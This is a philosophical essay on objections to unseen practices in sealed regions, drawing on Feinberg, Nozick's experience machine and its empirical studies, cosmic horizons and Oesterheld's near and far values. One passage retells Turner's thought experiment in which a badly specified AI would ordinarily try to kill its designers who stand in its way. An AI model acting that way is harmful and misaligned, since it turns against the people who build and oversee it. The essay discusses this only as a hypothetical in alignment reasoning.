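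Offence in this sense has to be felt. Simpson quotes the legal philosopher Douglas Husak, who said that people can be harmed without knowing it but can't be offended without "the appropriate mental experience". If nobody in A ever thought about B's region, nothing B did there could offend them. Feinberg also counted preventing serious offence as a reason for a criminal ban only if probably no other means would work as well without sacrificing more of other values. A cheap and reliable seal would be such a means, so on his principle A's offence would not support a ban on B's practice.

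Feinberg treated what he called profound offence separately from ordinary offence. According to Stanley Brubaker's 1986 review of *Offense to Others*, profound offence feels deeper than even a gross annoyance, and merely knowing about the act is enough to cause it. It is also impersonal, because the person who feels it is defending a moral standard rather than her own comfort. Feinberg's examples include cannibalism, the mutilation of corpses and the desecration of religious icons.

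Profound offence also differs from ordinary offence in that people are offended because they think the act is wrong, rather than thinking it wrong because it offends them. A revolting smell on a bus would be unobjectionable if nobody minded it, but someone appalled by cannibalism does not think it would become acceptable if people stopped being appalled.

Bare knowledge can also cause a more personal offence. Feinberg made an exception for a widow who learns that her late husband's face was smashed to bits in a scientific experiment. Although she saw nothing, Feinberg thought she had a claim that a stranger would lack, because it was her husband. Keeping the experiment secret would have spared her the distress, but she would probably think the researchers owed her more than secrecy.

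### Feinberg's dilemma

Feinberg thought people who want to punish unwitnessed, harmless conduct because it offends them face a dilemma. In a passage reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023), he wrote that they must base their argument either on the offence principle or on "the illiberal principle of legal moralism". Legal moralism holds that the state may sometimes prohibit conduct because it is inherently immoral, even without harm or offence.

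Objectors might appeal to offence. Feinberg's test weighs how serious the offence is, including how easily people could avoid it, against how reasonable the conduct is. How reasonable it is depends partly on how much it matters to those who engage in it, whether they could do it somewhere less offensive, and whether they act out of spite. Conduct that is out of sight and not meant to provoke anyone is reasonable by most of these standards. The only offence left is the discomfort of knowing about it, which Feinberg thought too slight to justify a ban.

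Objectors may say instead that they object because the act is wrong, not because it causes them discomfort. This describes profound offence more accurately, but it is legal moralism, which liberals reject. According to Brubaker, Feinberg expected offended people's "moral fervor" to "seep out like air through a punctured inner tube" once they recognised that the act violated nobody's rights and so was not truly wrongful.

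A faces a similar choice when it negotiates with B. B can reasonably offer a seal if A complains of distress, but a seal doesn't address the complaint that the practice is wrong. Both sides could easily confuse the two complaints. In the earlier worked example, A might report a single 10-point objection to the unseen practice. B might then think that a seal would remove all 10 points, when it could remove at most the 4 that came from A's belief.

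Feinberg may have been too quick to call the distress slight. Knowing about a distant atrocity can ruin someone's week, and resting on a moral judgement doesn't make the distress any weaker. Cohen-Almagor (2020), in *Taking Profound Offence Seriously*, discusses a serious case from 1977, when an American Nazi party announced an assembly in Skokie, a Chicago suburb where hundreds of Holocaust survivors lived. The survivors could have stayed at home, drawn the curtains and blocked their ears, but they would still have had to live with knowing that Nazis were in their neighbourhood. The courts allowed the march, and Cohen-Almagor thinks they failed to take this anguish seriously.

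The survivors, however, were targets, whereas B may never think about A. The party's leader chose Skokie because so many survivors lived there, and Cohen-Almagor argues that the offence attacked their dignity. But he gives no weight to the distress of racists who see a white woman holding hands with a black man, because he considers its origin morally deficient.

A seal could be used without distinguishing between these cases. This seems an advantage, because it could relieve a racist community's distress without anyone having to concede that the distress was justified or restrict anybody's marriage. But a community that objected to torture might resent being offered the same remedy, since it could be offered without anyone deciding whether the community was right about torture.

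Complaining that the practice is wrong also commits A to less than Feinberg's dilemma may suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* explains that legal moralists generally treat wrongness as a reason for prohibition that other considerations can outweigh. Devlin himself thought homosexual acts immoral, but thought liberty defeated the case for punishing them when they were consensual and private. Similarly, A could maintain that B's practice is wrong and still sign, because it values B's independence or because fighting would be worse. A would then be tolerating the practice, which it could do with or without a seal.

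### An argument for people who are already liberals

Brubaker admired Feinberg's book but doubted that the dilemma would persuade anyone who was not already a liberal. Feinberg's own method was to show readers that his conclusions fitted their existing convictions better than the alternatives did. Brubaker wrote that someone profoundly offended by incest or the mutilation of corpses will not give up that conviction on hearing that liberals "by definition" cannot act on it. She is more likely to take this as a reason to reject liberalism.

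This is a bigger problem for a settlement than for a state. A liberal majority can pass a law and enforce it against people who don't accept the reasoning behind it. A settlement needs A's agreement, and A may not be liberal. If A thinks some acts are wrong whether or not they violate rights, B can't get that agreement by explaining that its practice violates nobody's rights.

Brubaker also argued that liberals already give more weight to distress at bare knowledge than they admit. In an earlier essay, Feinberg had written that punishment differs from mere penalties, such as licensing fees and taxes, because it expresses condemnation. Brubaker reasoned that the state could prevent harm and direct offence with only the hard treatment needed to deter and rehabilitate criminals, so the additional condemnation must serve to relieve the profound offence that the public feels on learning of a crime.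 If so, liberals who accept ordinary punishment are acting on the kind of distress that they say the law should ignore.

Feinberg (1987), in *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, answered Devlin's related argument that liberals could not consistently let judges punish more wicked offenders more severely. He replied that an institution's purpose can differ from the rules it needs to operate fairly. The purpose of football is exercise and entertainment rather than moral improvement, but officials still treat a deliberate foul as worse than an accidental one. Similarly, the purpose of criminal law can be to prevent harm and offence, even though it works by attaching a moral stigma to people, and fairness requires the stigma to match the blame.

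This reply probably works against Brubaker too. A liberal can want murderers condemned without thinking that the law exists to relieve everyone else's distress. But the murder example also shows that a seal might achieve little. If a government stopped the press from reporting murders, the public would feel less distress, but nobody would think that the public's complaint about murder had been dealt with. Brubaker considered the distress of merely knowing about an act insignificant compared with the judgement that the act is wrong.

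### Whether the distress is worth keeping

Waldron (1987), in *Mill and the value of moral distress*, argued that Mill must have regarded distress like A's as good, whereas everyone discussed so far has treated it as bad, even if only slightly. To decide whether moral distress counted as harm for Mill, Waldron looked at Mill's reasons for protecting liberty, because he thought analysing the word "harm" would not settle the question. One of those reasons was that moral confrontation shatters complacency and so leads to social progress. People are likely to be upset when their complacency is shattered, and Mill could hardly have wanted society to protect them from an experience he thought did so much good.

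According to The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, Mill did not think that conduct of this sort harmed others at all, so he had no harm to weigh against its benefits. This is a stronger claim than that liberty outweighs distress.

Wright (2024), in *Harm and Offense Today*, is less optimistic about confrontation. He points out that distress may lead to extreme polarisation, chronic distrust and mutual hostility instead of moral progress.

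On Waldron's reading of Mill, the relief that a seal brings to A counts against the seal. A's members would no longer have to defend their way of life against a living alternative, and B's would never hear A's criticisms. A would lose the chance to discover that it was mistaken about the practice, or to persuade B if it was right. Wright's worry, however, is a reason to separate communities that have argued for generations and only come to hate each other more. Which consideration matters more depends largely on whether contact would ever change anyone's mind, and that probably varies from one pair of communities to another.

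The amount of distress may also depend on how a settlement responds to it. Simpson argues that regulating offence can increase it by making people more prone to it. He distinguishes raw offence, the immediate aversion to a foul smell or a gory picture, from processed offence, in which a person dwells on what happened and what it meant. Distress at bare knowledge is presumably mostly processed, since there is nothing to see or smell. If B made concessions in proportion to A's distress, A would have a reason to encourage its members to dwell on B's practice. A seal is less likely to have this effect, because it gives A's members nothing new to dwell on. However, a community that had won a seal by complaining might learn to complain more.

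### When distress is a symptom

If A is distressed because it judges B's practice to be wrong, a seal may remove the distress, but it doesn't answer A's objection, because B is still doing what A thinks is wrong. Hart and Feinberg were asking what a state may punish, so they could conclude that bare-knowledge distress doesn't justify punishment without settling whether hiding the conduct would meet the objection.

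We can test whether distress is the real complaint by imagining a drug that removes it. A's members would still know about the practice and think it wrong, but it would no longer upset them. Someone who feels sick at the thought of people eating insects, but sees nothing wrong with it, should welcome the drug. She should equally welcome a seal that kept her from knowing. Someone who objects to cruelty would probably say that both the drug and the seal miss the point. She might also refuse the drug because she thinks cruelty ought to upset people and doesn't want to become callous, but that reason also depends on her judgement that cruelty is bad.

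Some objectors fear the practice will have consequences for them. Wright mentions religious believers who expect God to punish them if they fail to prevent others from doing what he forbids, even in private. A seal offers them no safety, because it hides nothing from God. They may even think it makes matters worse, since by signing the treaty they would give up any chance of stopping the sin.

Hart wanted the law to leave alone what consenting adults do in private. A region also contains children, perhaps animals, and people who would leave if they could, and a seal hides what happens to all of them. Hart did not think that his argument protected cruelty. He said that laws against cruelty to animals can be understood as concerned with the animals' suffering rather than with the immorality of torturing them. If B's practice has victims, A can object on their behalf, and its own distress is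 irrelevant.

If the practice has no victims, A's complaint rests on its judgement that the practice is wrong. This is an external preference, meaning a preference about other people's lives or conduct. Ronald Dworkin and Amartya Sen both asked whether social decisions should count such preferences.

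## What the experience machine shows about hidden facts

If people cared only about what they experience and believe, hiding a practice well enough could meet any objection to it. Someone who is profoundly offended will say that she objects to the act itself, but she could be wrong about her own motives. The best-known evidence that people want more than pleasant experiences is a thought experiment in which they can trade their real lives for better ones that exist only in their heads.

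### A life in the tank

*The Experience Machine*, a few paragraphs in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), describes a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose your next experiences from a large library. Other people could plug in too, so you wouldn't have to stay outside to look after them.

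Nozick thought we would refuse, and gave three reasons. We want to write the novel ourselves, not just feel as if we were. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years isn't brave or cowardly, kind or cruel. Finally, the machine would confine us to a world that people have made, with no contact with any deeper reality.

He then tried to fix the machine's shortcomings by imagining two more. A transformation machine could first turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be. A result machine could then produce any result in the world that you would have produced yourself. He thought something would still be missing, because these machines would live our lives for us. He suggested that we may want to live our own lives "in contact with reality".

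In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick made the choice to enter the machine permanent and added that you would forget having made it. He also described a case without a machine, in which your child has a happy life that depends on deceptions she never detects. Critics only pretend to admire her work, her partner has secret affairs, and her own children detest her. Few parents would wish for this. Nozick explained that a deceived person wants people to love her, not only the pleasure of thinking they do, and that she feels this pleasure because she thinks they love her.

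### The argument against hedonism

Nozick was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the view that pleasures and pains alone determine how good a life is for the person who lives it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that the argument applies equally to any mental-state theory of well-being, on which only how your life feels from the inside is good or bad for you. One such theory holds that you are well off to the extent that you believe you are getting what you want. On that theory, if A believed that B had given up the practice, A would be equally well off whether or not B really had.

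The argument can be set out as follows:

1. If hedonism is true, a life with more pleasure and less pain is better for the person who lives it.
2. Your life in the machine would have more pleasure and less pain than your life outside.
3. So, if hedonism is true, the machine would be better for you.
4. The machine would not be better for you.
5. So hedonism is false.

Premise 2 is part of the story, so the argument depends on premise 4. The usual evidence for premise 4 is that most people would refuse to plug in. But people can value something that isn't good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the case to wealth, which most people value, though someone who doesn't isn't necessarily making a mistake. It suggests a more modest argument, that the best explanation of why so many people would refuse to plug in is that contact with reality matters to them because it really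 is valuable. A rival explanation could weaken this argument.

Nozick wrote that contact with reality matters "whether or not we desire it", and that this is why we desire it. If our wanting it were what made it matter, life in the tank would be perfectly good for the minority who would be glad to plug in.

### What a refusal is about

Feldman (2011), in *What we learn from the experience machine*, suggested that Nozick's passage might work like a Rorschach test, since different readers find different arguments in it. Readers could draw at least these conclusions:

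- People want more than experiences.
- More than experience is good for people.
- People care about what happens in regions they will never see.

Refusing the machine is fairly direct evidence that people want more than experiences. Someone who turns down a lifetime of better experiences must want something else, unless she has misunderstood the offer or chosen irrationally.

It is much less clear that anything besides experience is good for her. People want things besides their own well-being. A father might agree that the tank would be wonderful for him but still stay out because his children need him. Nozick told readers to ignore such reasons, but they may not have done so.

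Asking people directly about well-being doesn't help much. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) describes asking people without philosophical training whether an event can make your life better or worse if you never experience its effects. They answer confidently, then often contradict themselves when he asks about an insult behind your back that you never learn of.

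A question from an economics experiment separates what people want from what is good for them in a different way. The plan for the experiment, *Red or Blue Pill?* (Arrieta and Bolte 2023), describes a flood that leaves families in a small Arkansas town homeless. The government raises John's taxes by $100 to help them. John never hears of the flood, but he would gladly have given the $100 if he had known. The question is whether the tax makes him better or worse off. One could say that the government did what John would have wanted and still doubt that this did him any good.

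The experience machine does not show that people care about regions they will never see. If one of A's members plugs in, the state of A's region (*a*) changes a great deal, but the state of B's region (*b*) stays the same. The choice whether to plug in therefore can't reveal a state-based objection to what B does.

A person can also have one of these attitudes without the other. A hermit might insist on living a real life and have no interest in what happens in the next valley. A rich woman might leave her fortune to famine relief, to feed people she will never hear of again, and then plug into the machine. She cares more about hidden facts than the hermit does.

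Nozick's dissatisfaction with the result machine shows the same gap. If that machine built a hospital, the patients would recover, and you would lack only having built it yourself. A has no such complaint and would presumably be satisfied if the practice in B's region ended without A's involvement. "A Closer Look at Nozick's Experience Machine" (*The Philosopher*, 2015) argues that Nozick's case would have been more effective if the choice had also affected other people.

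Applying the experience machine to B's region requires a further premise, perhaps that whatever makes people care about hidden facts in their own lives also makes them care about hidden facts in strangers' lives. Nozick's remarks about deception give this premise some support. The deceived child is pleased because she thinks her partner is faithful, and A is distressed because it thinks B's practice is wrong. In both cases the feeling depends on an attitude to something outside the mind. That removes one general reason for doubting A, the idea that all preferences are really about one's own feelings.

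But people have special reasons to care whether their own partners are faithful. They may not care at all about strangers' marriages, so Derek Parfit's example of a stranger met on a train is a harder test. The premise is probably true of some people and some facts, and one would have to check whether it is true of A and this practice.

### People who are already plugged in

The main rival explanation of the refusals is status quo bias, which Weijers's *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* describes as an irrational preference for things to remain the same. Nozick's readers start out in the real world, or assume they do, and plugging in would be an enormous change. They might refuse because of the change but say they refuse because they value reality.

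Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the offer. He asked American undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole lives had been a program in an experience machine, and that they could now stay or leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when he said nothing about their real lives, 13% when he said they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and 50% when he said they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

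De Brigard had only 24 students in each group. The 54% was 13 students and the 50% was 12, so the groups given an unknown life and a life of luxury in Monaco differed by one person. The 95% confidence interval for the 54% runs from about 35% to 72%.

The prison result is weak evidence of how much people value reality, because a hedonist and someone who values truth could both have good reasons to stay out of prison. Nozick had explicitly set aside comparisons with terrible alternatives. The Monaco result is more informative, because half the students stayed even though both pleasure and reality seem to favour leaving.

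De Brigard concluded that reluctance to plug in is not evidence that people value being in touch with reality. This seems too strong. In his version, any preference for staying where they were would have worked against reality, yet about half the students still chose reality. But students who knew nothing about their real lives may have expected them to be about as pleasant as the simulated ones, so curiosity could have been enough to make them leave. The reversed case weakens the original evidence without showing that people are indifferent to reality. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still defends bias as the explanation. He adds that aversion to risk may also influence people's choices, and points to people who find meaning and fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

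Another philosopher, Basil Smith, argued that staying in the machine need not be irrational, because people who left would lose everyone they seemed to know and every familiar place. In one of De Brigard's further versions, which emphasised how different the real life would be, 59% stayed. Smith put a similar question to a more varied sample in two countries, stressing that people would have to start their lives again, and 71% stayed.

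Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, reports two surveys that tested how much relationships matter. He asked 140 Americans, recruited online, whether accepting a permanent place in a machine would be the best thing for them, ignoring the effects on anyone else, and 58% said they should stay out. He then asked 101 people the same question, but added that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and could no longer be reached, though the respondent's machine would simulate them. Only 32% of this group said they should stay out.

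Much of what looks like attachment to reality may therefore be attachment to particular people. This is a reason to be cautious about using the machine as evidence about A, whose members have no friends in B's region and may never have met anyone from it. People's answers may also depend on how well their lives are going. Weijers (2018) reports in *Experience Machine Experiments* that people in the larger survey who had often felt depressed during the past week were more likely to accept the machine, although he had not yet corrected for the number of factors he tested.

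### Choosing for a stranger, and taking a pill

For the 2013 paper, Weijers gave each of a group of first-year philosophy and marketing students one of seven written scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (84%) preferred reality. Another group read about a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. Weijers expected people to be less biased about a stranger's life than their own, and because Boris had divided his life evenly between the machine and reality, neither option simply continued the life he knew. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 55% of this group favoured the machine.

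Not all of this change is due to status quo bias. In later slides, Weijers attributes 16 points of a 40-point difference between the scenarios to removing various distractions from Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to the even split of Boris's past. Choosing for a stranger may reduce bias, but it may also make people more willing to gamble with somebody else's contact with reality. Weijers concluded only that his improved scenario doesn't provide strong evidence for or against mental-state theories.

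The students who read about Boris were judging somebody else's life, as A does when it objects to B, but they judged what would be best for him. A can agree that B's members enjoy the practice, and even that it is good for them, and still want it not to happen.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of participants would plug into the experience machine, while 53% would take an experience pill. A pill is more familiar than the machine, which may explain some of the difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. Someone who takes it keeps her real job and friends but feels better about them than the facts warrant.

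The pill therefore resembles the imaginary drug that would relieve A's distress while leaving A aware of the practice, rather than a false belief that B has stopped. If 53% of A's members would take the drug, it wouldn't follow that 53% would accept the false belief.

### Answers that break the rules

People also refuse the machine for reasons that the story rules out, such as the worry that it will break down, though Nozick stipulates that it works. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. Weijers found it in 34% of the students who refused the original machine, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent it. Guido Löhr (2018) looked for both imaginative resistance and the opposite mistake of adding features that the story doesn't contain. He found one or the other in 46% of philosophers who chose reality and 39% of laypeople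 who did.

This objection reduces the majority for reality but doesn't remove it. If we discard 34% of the 66 refusals, about 44 are left, compared with 13 acceptances, so 77% of the remaining answers still favor reality. Some of the discarded answers may also deserve to count. Weijers treated calling the machine "unnatural" as a sign of an overactive imagination, but the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing it.

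Other people refused for moral reasons. One of Weijers's participants mentioned responsibilities to others. Among Löhr's philosophers, one said they could not ignore their husband and son, and another wrote that his girlfriend would be sad. These answers complicate tests of hedonism, because the question was supposed to be about the respondent's own good.

These answers may be the most useful in the literature for a settlement. A man in the tank would never find out that his girlfriend was sad, and the machine would presumably give him a simulated girlfriend who was delighted with him. If her real sadness still gives him a reason to refuse, he has a state-based preference about another person's life. His case is very different from A's objection, since he loves her and would be the cause of her sadness, but it shows that people sometimes care about what happens to others even when they would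 never find out about it.

Kelly Inglis (2021) moved even further from the chooser's own life. She asked participants at a Chinese university to imagine a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces constant pleasure, like a permanent heroin high, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% thought it a good future that we should want to achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that making the machine universal may prompt moral judgements instead of judgements about well-being. That is a fair criticism of Inglis's case against hedonism, but A is also making a moral judgement about how everyone lives. Inglis's participants were judging a future that included people like themselves, so the result doesn't show how they would feel about such a future in a sealed region.

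### Lives that feel the same

Some philosophers avoid status quo bias by comparing two lives that feel exactly alike. Shelly Kagan (1994) compares a businessman whose family and colleagues love and respect him with one who has the same experiences but whose family and colleagues are deceiving him for gain. Roger Crisp (2006) compares a person who writes a great novel and makes important discoveries with one who has the same experiences in a machine. Hedonism implies that the lives in each pair are equally good, but most readers seem to think otherwise.

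When Richard Rowland (2017) asked people which of two equally pleasant lives a stranger should choose, more than 90% chose the real one, but they were not given the option of answering that the lives were equally good. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, choosing the real life meant giving up no pleasure, so even someone who thinks hedonism is 99% likely to be true should choose it, given the 1% chance that reality matters. To find out how much people value a hidden fact, researchers have to make them give something up for it.

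Arrieta and Bolte designed an experiment that does this. Participants make choices for another participant, called Alex, who wants two economics books with handwritten notes from their authors. He could receive books with the original notes or with forged ones, and nobody, including Alex, could tell them apart afterwards. Participants say how much of a surprise bonus they would take from Alex to get him the originals, both when he will know which books he has and when he won't.

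*What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, by Arrieta Zefferino, summarizes results from choices of this sort. It reports that 42% of participants treated a person's welfare as independent of his beliefs, 22% thought that only beliefs mattered, and 29% cared about both. So 71% gave some weight to what was true. The average participant also valued accurate beliefs.

This is better evidence about hidden facts than the experience machine, because nobody has to imagine life in a tank, Alex loses no friends, and his welfare can depend on a fact he will never discover. But the books belong to Alex. Someone who would give up part of a bonus to get Alex real notes might not give up anything to change what a stranger does with the stranger's own books.

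### A false belief for a whole community

None of these studies covered a neighbour's conduct, so the following case is invented here to fit a settlement. B offers A a treatment that will give A's members and their descendants a lasting belief that the practice has ended everywhere. In fact, B will continue it. A's members will keep their real families and work, forget the offer, and never discover the truth. If A declines, B will still continue the practice, and A will know it.

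With the border sealed, the points from the earlier worked example are 4 for being certain of the practice, 6 for the practice itself, and *d* for being deceived about it. A loses 6 + *d* points with the treatment and 10 without it, so A should accept the treatment if *d* is less than 4.

The 6 points make no difference to this choice, because the practice goes on either way. An objector who hates the practice might accept in order to sleep better, and one who hardly minds it might refuse because she can't stand being fooled. So if A refuses, B can conclude only that A minds the deception more than the knowledge, not that A has a state-based objection to the practice.

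The experience machine is mainly evidence about *d*. It suggests that many people don't want their happiness to rest on a delusion, and that some would give up a great deal of happiness to avoid it. This also applies to the treatment, though probably less strongly, because the treatment gives A only one false belief about a distant place, while the machine makes nearly everything in a person's life false. A's members would still do real things, be real people and love each other, so most of Nozick's reasons for refusing the machine wouldn't apply to them.

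B could learn more by offering an alternative to the treatment. Suppose that, when the treaty is signed, B agrees to draw lots and give up the practice for good with probability *q*. A will learn the result and believe it. A's expected loss from the draw is 10(1 − *q*), so if A doesn't mind deception, it should prefer the draw whenever *q* is above 0.4. An objector who cares only about what she believes would choose the treatment unless the draw were certain to end the practice, while one who cares only about the practice itself would choose the draw if it had any chance of ending it.

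A dislike of deception would distort this test. If *d* is 2, A loses 8 points with the treatment and should prefer the draw once *q* is above 0.2. A would then seem to care more about the practice than it does. To avoid this, B could leave A unsure instead of deceiving it. Suppose A's members will forget the choice and always think it 50% likely that the practice continues, whatever happens in B's region. They must choose between ending the practice and letting it continue in return for a gift, which they will later attribute to luck. Their later beliefs about the practice are the same either way, so the smallest gift they would accept measures how much they care about the practice itself. This resembles the choice about Alex's books, where participants could give up money to change a fact that Alex would never learn.

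Imaginative resistance would probably be as much of a problem here as it was with the machine. A's members might doubt that a false belief could last for centuries or that B would keep its side of the bargain. These doubts would be sensible in a real negotiation, so an experimenter would have to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

Status quo bias could push in either direction. The founders of A know about the practice, and declining the treatment would leave them as they are. Their great-grandchildren would grow up believing that the practice had ended long ago. If someone offered to tell them the truth, they would be in much the same position as De Brigard's students, and many of them might prefer to stay as they were. That preference would be weak evidence about whether the founders should have accepted the treatment, since the great-grandchildren would be attached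 to a belief that the founders had chosen for them.

No one could predict A's answer from the published percentages either. Most participants answered for themselves or for one other person, and were usually asked what would be good for that person. A's members would be deciding for a whole community about something they think is wrong. If the practice has victims, A's members would also be agreeing to forget those victims. Nozick could tell his readers that nobody outside the tank needed their help, but B can't truthfully tell A that.

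## Caring about places from which no information can arrive

An objector may refuse a seal because it doubts that the seal will hold. If A expects rumours to leak out of B's region, its refusal is weak evidence that it minds what B does there unseen. Thought experiments can remove this doubt by making the barrier unbreakable, and the laws of physics may allow barriers that are almost as good.

### A universe in two halves

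Alex Turner's essay *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* describes a universe with two halves. You live in the left half and write a utility function for a very capable AI, which then operates in the uninhabited right half. After that, neither half can affect the other, and you learn nothing about the AI's half until the end of time. Your utility for a whole history is *u*(left) + *u*(right).

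An AI with badly chosen goals might ordinarily try to kill you, because you could get in its way. Here it has no reason to, because the barrier stops the two halves of the universe from affecting each other. If the AI judges actions by what they cause, your half only adds a constant to its expected utility. But if you chose its goals badly, *u*(right) will still be much lower than you hoped, and that lowers your total utility, which includes both halves.

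One commenter thought people calculate utility from their observations, and so couldn't see how the right half could contribute to it. Turner replied, much as de Blanc had, that you can predict how that half will develop and care about the prediction now. He would rather start a universe that fills with flourishing than one that fills with suffering, even if he never observed the result.

The commenter still preferred to tie utility to the state a person perceives or expects, but added that we don't watch most of what is within our reach either. He had to imagine those places just as he would have to imagine inaccessible ones. This seems right, and it helps the objector. If she cares about a valley she could visit but never will, it is hard to see why walling it off should change her mind.

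### Whether the barrier lowers the stakes

Turner thought the divided universe lowered the stakes because a badly designed AI could no longer kill you and your civilisation. Another commenter replied that this follows only if you and your civilisation count for nearly everything in your utility function. In that case, the stakes are lower only because you never cared much about the right half, and the thought experiment is "just setting the coefficient of u(right) very low".

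Both have a point, as some invented numbers show. Let *c* be the coefficient, so that a history is worth *u*(left) + *c* × *u*(right), and suppose each half is worth 100 if it goes well and 0 if it is ruined. Without the barrier, the AI could ruin both halves, a loss of 100 + 100*c*. With the barrier, it could ruin only the right half, a loss of 100*c*. The barrier therefore reduces the possible loss even if *c* is 1 and you care about both halves equally. But the remaining loss is small only if *c* is small, and the barrier does not change *c*.

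Turner also expected most mistakes to leave the right half worthless rather than terrible, because an AI would have to be quite close to what its designers wanted before it would create humans and harm them. In a settlement, A can't expect B's region to be merely worthless, because B values the practice and will continue it deliberately. If A rates B's region at −300 and its own at 100, a perfect barrier protects the 100 but still leaves A with a total of −200.

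Another comment pointed out that the designer has to get everything right the first time, because no feedback can cross the barrier. A is in the same position when it signs. If it wants B to spare animals, for example, it has to settle that before the border closes.

### Galaxies beyond the horizon

In the standard model of cosmology, dark energy keeps a constant density as space expands, so the expansion accelerates. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, worked out how this limits a civilisation that spreads through space. A signal that leaves Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. That sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe, and about three of them move out of reach every year.

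Cosmologists call the edge of this sphere the event horizon. Objects beyond it have already emitted the last light that will reach us, as *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) explains, and no signal we send today will reach them. Most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). The images show light these galaxies emitted long ago, and we will never see them as they are now.

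Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years even the nearest groups of galaxies will be out of contact with our own group of 55. He suggests that this isolation might allow each outpost "much more liberty in how it is run", since a disaster in one could no longer spread to the others. An objector with a state-based preference may not welcome B's extra liberty, because B could use it for the practice. Settlers could cut themselves off sooner by travelling more than about 8.2 billion light years. Even if they travelled at the speed of light, they could never return or get a message home. If B's founders settled beyond that distance, A would never hear what they did there.

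Isolation on this scale might even cause communities to forget one another, which some treaties would otherwise have to arrange. *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology* (2007) argues that astronomers in the far future would see only their own cluster of galaxies and conclude that they lived in a static "island universe". If A's descendants lost their records, nothing in the sky would suggest that B's region had ever existed.

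The horizon may not be permanent, however. In 2025, a team mapping almost 50 million galaxies with the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument reported signs that dark energy is weakening. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes the cosmologist George Efstathiou, who says the team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, and that he is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong. The Astronomer Royal for Scotland, Catherine Heymans, is "very convinced" by the result. In June, Lea (2026) reported in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* that the expansion is still speeding up, but this doesn't show whether it will continue to do so.

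Ahmad, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Does DESI point towards transient cosmic acceleration?*, describe a model in which the acceleration of cosmic expansion is temporary and the expansion later slows almost to a standstill. Signals could then eventually cross any distance. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted a different model and found a 93.8% probability that the expansion will reverse and the universe collapse. That figure depends on the model and on the data he chose, but a collapse would bring separated galaxies back together. Either outcome should worry an objector who only wants never to know about the practice, but it makes no difference to one who objects to the practice itself.

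### Near values and far values

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld asks whether civilisations that can never interact might still cooperate. He starts from a game in which 20 people each choose, without communicating, between giving every other player $2 and taking $5 for themselves. Each player gets $5 if everyone takes and $38 if everyone gives. When the players think alike, one player's decision to give is evidence that the others will give too. By the same reasoning, a civilisation that promotes the values of distant strangers gains evidence that similar strangers are promoting its own values.

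This could only appeal to agents who care what happens in places they can't reach, which Oesterheld lists as a precondition. He imagines a species called the Namuhs, who live in an inaccessible part of the multiverse and care only about things that involve Namuhs. They would value nothing we could do here. But they would also be ideal partners in a settlement, because they would never object to anything in another region that didn't affect Namuhs.

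Most people care more about what is near, although they are not Namuhs. Oesterheld observes that most people in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond but give fairly little to charity, and mostly to local causes. He infers that they are somewhat altruistic and that distance reduces their concern.

Distance can also change what people object to. Many people who favour legalising cannabis would be uncomfortable if their spouse or daughter smoked it regularly. Oesterheld calls preferences about nearby things "near values" and those about distant things "far values". He draws on construal level theory, according to which people think more abstractly about things that are remote in space or time, socially distant, or unlikely. In one set of studies he cites, researchers asked people how a change such as legalising cannabis would affect society in 2050. The only consistent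 predictor of support for the change was whether they thought it would make people more caring and moral. Other researchers found that abstract thinking weakens people's preferences for loyalty, authority and purity, and that people are more relativist when they judge the acts of extraterrestrials or of other cultures.

If these findings apply to a settlement, distance alone might achieve much of what B wants from a seal, at least for some objections. A might stop caring whether B's members obey their elders or eat unclean food, but still care whether they torture anyone. But the evidence is thin. Oesterheld warns that studies in social psychology often fail to replicate, and he found almost no research on how people care about alien civilisations.

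He also considers whether only moral preferences should count. He regards his wish for distant beings to be happy as moral, but wouldn't call a wish for their civilisations to be fascinating or beautiful moral. He concludes that cooperation doesn't need this distinction, because it depends on which preferences guide an agent's actions. The distinction can be ignored for a similar reason when a settlement needs A's consent. If A would refuse to sign because it finds B's plans ugly, B has to deal with that refusal whether or not ugliness is a moral matter.

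B may say that A's concern for distant places is a confusion that reflection would correct. Oesterheld leaves open whether the gap between near and far values is a bias, and if so, which side is mistaken. Abstract thinking frees people from local pressures, but they may fail to picture the distant situation at all. He also distrusts people who predict that others will come to agree with them. He is tempted to think deep ecologists would support intervening in nature if they understood how much wild animals suffer, but he realises they could reply that he has never properly contemplated nature's beauty.

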